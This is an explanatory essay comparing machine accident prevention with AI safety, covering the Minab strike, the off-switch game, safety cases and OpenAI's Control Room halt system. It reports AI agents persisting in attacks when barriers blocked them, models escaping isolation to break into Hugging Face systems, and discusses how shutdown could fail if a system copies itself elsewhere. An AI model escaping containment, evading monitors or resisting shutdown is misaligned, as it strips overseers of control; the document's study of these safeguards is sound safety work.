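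Safeguards against intentional harm must also withstand attempts to get around them, which a malfunctioning part such as a worn brake does not make. When one approach failed, the agent in AISI's test kept looking for another, as a person with a grudge would. Barriers do still work on such systems. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, the main reason given in its reasoning was a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an account. This is also worrying, because the model might attack more often where barriers are weaker.

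Responsibility is clearest when a person intends the harm, because a court can convict that person, though the employer may still have to explain why a former colleague's password worked. After a malfunction, the maker, integrator and employer can each be at fault. When a machine selects harm, the court has nobody new to punish, so responsibility rests with the people who trained, tested and deployed it. By Dennett's argument, a machine could one day be blamed, but that would not excuse the people who gave it a dangerous job.

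### A mixed case: the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US air strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the strike killed 123 schoolchildren. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

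The American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If checking each target properly took an analyst an hour, it would have taken 42 analysts working all 24 hours to check them.

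The causes of the strike are disputed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also cites the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. A Pentagon review reportedly named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and reliance on Palantir's system. The Pentagon has not published the review, so the role of AI remains unresolved. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as designed.

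The strike does not fit any one of the three cases. People intended to kill whoever they thought was at the site but, according to most of these accounts, did not intend to kill children. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the software had an aim of its own. As the United Nations finding shows, people can still be to blame for a strike made in error, because those who approve it have a duty to check what they are about to hit.

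The published schemes also divide this case among several categories. In Google DeepMind's terms, the recommendation would be a mistake if the software had no way to detect that the record was out of date. The staff cuts and the pace of the strikes look more like a structural risk. The case would not be misuse, since the military was apparently using the system for its intended purpose. "Malfunction", the nearest heading in the International AI Safety Report, fits badly if the software worked as programmed. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm only rarely, but they name military applications as one of two exceptions, because competition can push people to use AI even when the stakes are extreme.

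The weapon has no equivalent of a fence or a force limit, because its purpose is to do harm. Up-to-date information, an independent check, and a rule that nothing happens until the check is complete might have saved the children. Engineers use these same measures against error. Holding fire is a safe state that needs no power or software. But the military adopted the system for its speed, one target every 86 seconds, and each check slows it down.

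### Which safeguards need to know the cause

Some safeguards work the same way no matter what set the robot moving, while others depend on assumptions about the people or software around them.

| Safeguard | Against a malfunction | Against a person who intends harm | Against a harmful learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence beyond the arm's reach | Works | Works unless the person can bring the victim inside or start the robot during a visit | Works while people stay outside |
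| Motors too weak to injure | Works | Works unless someone fits a sharp tool | Works unless the robot picks one up |
| Speed or force limit in safety software | Works at its rated reliability | Fails if the person can change it | Works if the controller cannot change it |
| Two monitored channels | Detects most single faults | Adds little if one person can reach both | Works if the controller has no access to either |
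| Training the robot to refuse | No use against a broken part | Stops some requests | Uncertain, since refusals in text may not carry over to actions |

The strongest safeguards are physical. A fence that stops a robot with worn brakes also stops one whose software an intruder has altered, and a motor that can exert only 50 newtons cannot exceed that limit, whoever controls the robot. A force limit set in software works just as well until someone changes it, so access to the settings has become a matter of safety as well as computer security.

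AISI drew much the same lesson from its own incident, and now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. An integrator who puts a learned controller behind a fence and gives it no access to the safety settings already follows that rule, without first having to decide whether the controller could intend anything.

Fail-safe circuits also protect fairly well against intruders, because most of the faults an intruder could cause in them only stop the robot. But a walking humanoid can fall when it loses power, so an intruder who cuts the power at the right moment can make it fall on the person beside it.

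## What accident prevention can and cannot say about existential risk

A fence beyond the reach of a robot arm protects people whether the arm moves because of a worn brake or a harmful learned controller. Researchers disagree about how much such methods would help against existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some see this risk as further work for safety engineers. Others expect a sufficiently capable AI to defeat safeguards that work well on ordinary machines.

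### AI as a job for safety engineers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents often happen even when no part has failed, because people, software and machines control one another badly. A gate that stops the palletising robot but not the conveyor is a small example. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws lessons for AI from this approach. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, wants developers to define the conditions in which people will use an AI system and then assess the hazards of that use, much as an integrator does for a robot cell. Her method works better for a model built to read X-rays than for a general-purpose one, because nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

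In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support the engineering view with a survey of the research. They narrowed 2,783 search results to 383 papers and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety work. They also warn that presenting it mainly as a matter of extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

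The survey is good evidence that much AI safety research resembles ordinary engineering, but weaker evidence that ordinary engineering covers existential risk. Its search terms included "robust", which favours papers on noisy data. The least common of the eight types was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an AI would accept correction. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums where people concerned about extinction publish much of their work.

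People who start from existential risk also accept some continuity between it and accident prevention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that many principles relevant to existential safety have present-day counterparts. The main disagreement is whether the same methods would still work on a system more capable than the people guarding it.

### Why others expect the methods to fail

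The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might by mistake give a superintelligent system "goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains that such warnings usually rest on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to similar subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people without malice, because they might switch it off or it can use the material in their bodies.

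The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes that engineers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, instead of machines that pursue a fixed objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic, and argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would not get a second try, because engineers normally correct a design after it fails and this failure would leave nobody alive to do so.

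The orthogonality thesis shows that a capable system with a terrible goal is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to seek resources, but how far it would go depends on its goal. For example, a second warehouse would be of little use to a controller that has to stack 500 sacks by the end of the shift. The argument for existential risk is still serious because developers can't yet reliably check what goal a trained system has.

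### Positions in between

People usually picture an existential catastrophe from AI as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative path, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political, economic and social systems until a shock they could otherwise have withstood causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. For example, false information could erode trust in public institutions while AI-assisted attacks damage banks and power companies. A later crisis might then spread from one weakened system to the next.

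This makes everyday accident prevention directly relevant, since ordinary safeguards can target each of the smaller harms. It also suits Leveson's approach, because the danger comes from interactions that nobody would find by checking each system separately. The last step is the least certain. Societies have recovered from wars, famines and financial crises, so accumulated harms could be terrible without being permanent.

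In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They reject the idea that AI is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

Their advice is easier to justify than their prediction. Backup systems and well-defended networks are useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. But if AI became capable enough to overcome those defences, resilience against ordinary failures would not be enough.

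### Five assumptions of machine safety

Machine safety depends on assumptions that engineers seldom need to state, because a fenced robot satisfies them:

| Assumption | Fenced robot | Highly capable AI on a network |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard does not adapt to the safeguard | The arm does not search for gaps in the fence | The AI may plan a way round whatever blocks its aim |
| Engineers can estimate failure rates | Makers can test many identical contactors | Each new model differs, and the worst failure has never happened |
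| A safe state exists | Power off, brakes on | Switched off, if people can reach every copy |
| Reach and energy are bounded | Three metres from the base | Depends on its connections, accounts and influence over people |
| Accidents are survivable and teach | Investigators can learn from a death | The worst accident would leave no investigators |

### Hazards that adapt

Safety engineers can object that they have always dealt with intelligent opponents. Workers defeat interlocks on purpose, and the experts in the German survey thought this had happened to more than a third of protective devices.

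Accident prevention is a useful but limited guide to existential risk. A worker who defeats a gate switch wants to clear a jam and go home unhurt, so a hatch that makes the job quicker removes the motive for defeating the switch. Bostrom and Russell are concerned with a system that could find methods its designers never thought of, and whose aim might conflict with the safeguard.

Ralf Apfeld's order of measures against bypassing still makes sense for AI: first remove the motive, then obstruct bypassing, then watch for signs of it. Removing the motive would mean training systems whose aims do not conflict with human oversight, which nobody can yet do reliably. Obstruction can work on present systems, since practical barriers sometimes stopped the agent in the British institute's tests, but it will probably work less well as systems improve.

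### Failure rates nobody can measure

A manufacturer can estimate how often contactors fail by running a batch until some of them do, but nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction this way. If a catastrophe had the same probability every year, it would take about 3,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that this probability was below one in 1,000. Kasirzadeh notes that numerical estimates of existential risk rely on subjective probabilities and scarce data.

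Nuclear engineers also have few serious accidents to learn from, and they estimate the probability of one by combining the failure rates of many parts. An AI developer could try the same with containment, monitoring and a halt system. If each failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts.

The assumption that the three layers fail independently is hard to justify. If containment failed about once in 100 attempts, and one in ten of those failures had a cause that also defeated the other two layers, all three would fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. A system that planned ways around its safeguards would look for such a cause.

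Developers can measure how often a monitor misses deliberately planted violations and correct the faults they find, much as machine builders correct specification errors. Such measurements help to compare safeguards, but they do not give a probability of extinction.

### Reaching the safe state

An AI model stops computing when it loses power, so it has a better safe state than a walking humanoid, which falls. The difficulty is cutting the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Officials would first have to find the computers, and disconnecting them from the grid might not be enough, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent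 events kept running on backup power.

The analysis concerns a moderately dangerous system on identifiable computers in the United States. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. But Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would probably not work if a system could move to other computers faster than people could detect it and order a shutdown.

An engineer could reply that these are failures of preparation. A press is fitted with an off switch before it is used, so its owner doesn't need a court's permission to add one later. Likewise, developers can build a way to stop a model before they first run it, and can avoid running it on computers where the stop doesn't work.

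Switching off is the right response for a model on its developer's own computers, but it does not help once somebody else has a copy. It is also safe only if nothing vital depends on the AI. If a hospital relied on a model to schedule medicines, a sudden stop could harm patients, so the hospital would need staff who could take over.

### Reach without a fence

A bolted-down robot arm can only hit people within its reach, but an AI on a network can act through any machine or account it gains access to, and through people it persuades. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models moved beyond their intended boundaries in cybersecurity tests despite existing controls.

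However, a system's reach is partly a design choice. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to break the isolation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This isolation is the nearest equivalent to a fence outside the robot's restricted space.

The company later removes much of this fence because an isolated model is of limited use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that when employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and internal Slack messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, software that blocks dangerous requests, and monitoring. This is similar to replacing a robot's fence with speed and force limits, but engineers can measure a robot's force far more precisely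 than a model's intentions.

### Learning from accidents

Robot standards improved because people investigated accidents and changed the designs. Something similar is happening with AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, according to 日本時事新聞.

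People who expect more warnings of this kind can reasonably rely on the usual cycle of accident, investigation and stricter rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from a weak system may not apply to a strong one. Robot programmers have a similar problem when a program that works in slow motion behaves differently at full speed. They can leave the cell before the first fast run, but humanity has no equivalent way to withdraw before the first run of a superintelligent system.

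Surviving an accident doesn't guarantee that people learn from it either. The death at Ottogi SF closely repeated one of the early Japanese accidents. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, slow learning is dangerous because each accident leaves society a little less able to deal with the next.

This is the most important of the five assumptions for policy. If the worst accident might happen without a survivable one first as a warning, developers need convincing evidence of safety before they run the system, whereas with ordinary machines they can correct at least some mistakes afterwards.

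### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A robot can't block an ordinary emergency stop, because its arm can't reach the contactors that cut its power. A more capable machine might be able to disable its off switch, so researchers have asked when it would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

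*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with one human and one robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The human knows which value is correct but makes the wrong choice with probability e.

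| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Wait for a faultless human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs at rate e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e | 6 − 10e |

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents every loss. With a human who makes mistakes, waiting is better only if 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so e must be below 0.4.

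The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is bad. In this example, whenever that probability is below 0.5, waiting is better than acting only if the human's error rate is lower still. A robot that puts the chance that the action is good at 99% would wait only for a human who erred less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot is never worse off if it waits for a perfectly rational human's decision before acting. Waiting is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information about the action's value.

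They also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action of value U with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the error rate, and β measures how unreliable the human is. If β is 5, the human chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 45% of the time when only one is. The example's constant error rate is therefore a simplification.

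Giving some people an off switch would be a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and a toddler who pressed the switch would be unlikely to have a good reason.

### What the argument assumes

The robot in the game already aims to benefit the human. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does not, so it would gain nothing from the human's opinion. The argument therefore offers a way to design a machine that accepts being switched off, but not a way to make an existing machine with the wrong aim accept it.

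The game also assumes that waiting has no downside, that the human can judge the proposed action, and that there is only one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as a further limitation that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had another way to learn what the human wanted, it might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.

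*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulated the original game as one in which the players have incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objected that this version introduced an artificial setting, and modelled the exchange of messages instead. It found that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. Both papers explain why a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain of what an irrational human wants.

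The critique from research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, centres on that certainty. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth only 2 and waiting 5.5. The robot's overconfidence therefore makes it ignore the switch when it most needs correcting.

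Critics therefore want an AI that accepts shutdown even when it calculates that the human is making a mistake. Soares and colleagues tried this in 2015 by changing the robot's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot would still have no reason to protect the switch.

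Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that unconditional obedience is dangerous too, as the toddler example shows. A designer could also make the robot less confident. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective, and that the loss grows when it has more options.

The critics have the better case where a wrong action could be catastrophic and a needless stop would do little harm. Industrial emergency stops are based on the same reasoning, so they override everything else no matter who presses them. If the bad outcome in the example were −1,000 instead of −10, acting would be worth −394. Waiting for a human who made the wrong decision 5% of the time would be worth about −14, so the best choice would be to switch off without asking.

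### Hazard analysis and safety cases for AI

AI developers and researchers have adopted some methods from accident prevention, including Leveson's form of hazard analysis. The analyst examines each control action and identifies how it could be unsafe. For example, an order to halt an AI training job could be missing when needed, given when stopping would cause harm, given too late, or lifted too soon. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a monitor that sends its alert to someone who is asleep. The method does not require a failure rate, so it is useful for systems that nobody has run before.

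*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, cites another example, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied safety-engineering methods to the development of image generators. Such an analysis can find a missing safeguard or an unclear responsibility, but not a strategy that no analyst can imagine, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

Safety cases go further by requiring developers to argue that a system is safe enough. In a safety case for the palletising cell, the developers might argue that nobody can reach the moving arm, citing the fence dimensions, measured stopping times and fault test results. In a safety case for training an AI, the developers might argue that the model can't reach the internet. They could cite repeated attempts to break the isolation, but this evidence would be less convincing if the model in training were more capable than the models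 that made the attempts.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions receive. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

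OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. According to EconoTimes, the company has delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews resemble the acceptance tests for a robot cell, and the main difference is independence. OpenAI has outside parties test its most capable models before release, but its own safety advisory group may check the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. By contrast, EU law will require an independent body to assess a learned safety component in a machine.

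### OpenAI's halt system

The clearest equivalent of a robot's stop circuit is Control Room, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented in November 2026 as one of the company's research safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

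The stop acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, the output of frontier research models stops too. This is fail-safe design, like a gate circuit in which a broken wire stops the robot. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the system briefly stores the results of permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

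An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why a fast stop matters. An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the job for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its system now pauses a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

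As with a light curtain, the total response time includes detection. If monitors again needed 15 minutes to detect the problem, the 35 seconds would be less than 4% of the time from its start to the stop. A large group of agents could still do a lot in those 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent in a group that size took one action per second, the group would take 350,000 actions before the output stopped.

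A stopping time also doesn't measure reliability. To judge Control Room as they would a robot's stop circuit, engineers would need to know how often monitors miss a problem and how often the halt fails. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, so it would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Within those limits it is a real improvement, because a stop that took people hours now takes less than a minute.

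### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of the existential-risk debate argue that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, false information and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and answered questions about their concerns.

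Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, describes the study as the first to provide systematic data on the question.

The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that hearing about extinction makes people forget about bias or unemployment. But they measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, not how legislators spend their time or how foundations and companies divide their budgets. Those decisions involve trade-offs even when people worry about both kinds of risk, because a safety team that assigns engineers to one has fewer left for the other.

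Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to gain support for safety measures. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not led to lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. This is compatible with the Zurich study, since a message can fail to mobilise people without distracting them from anything else.
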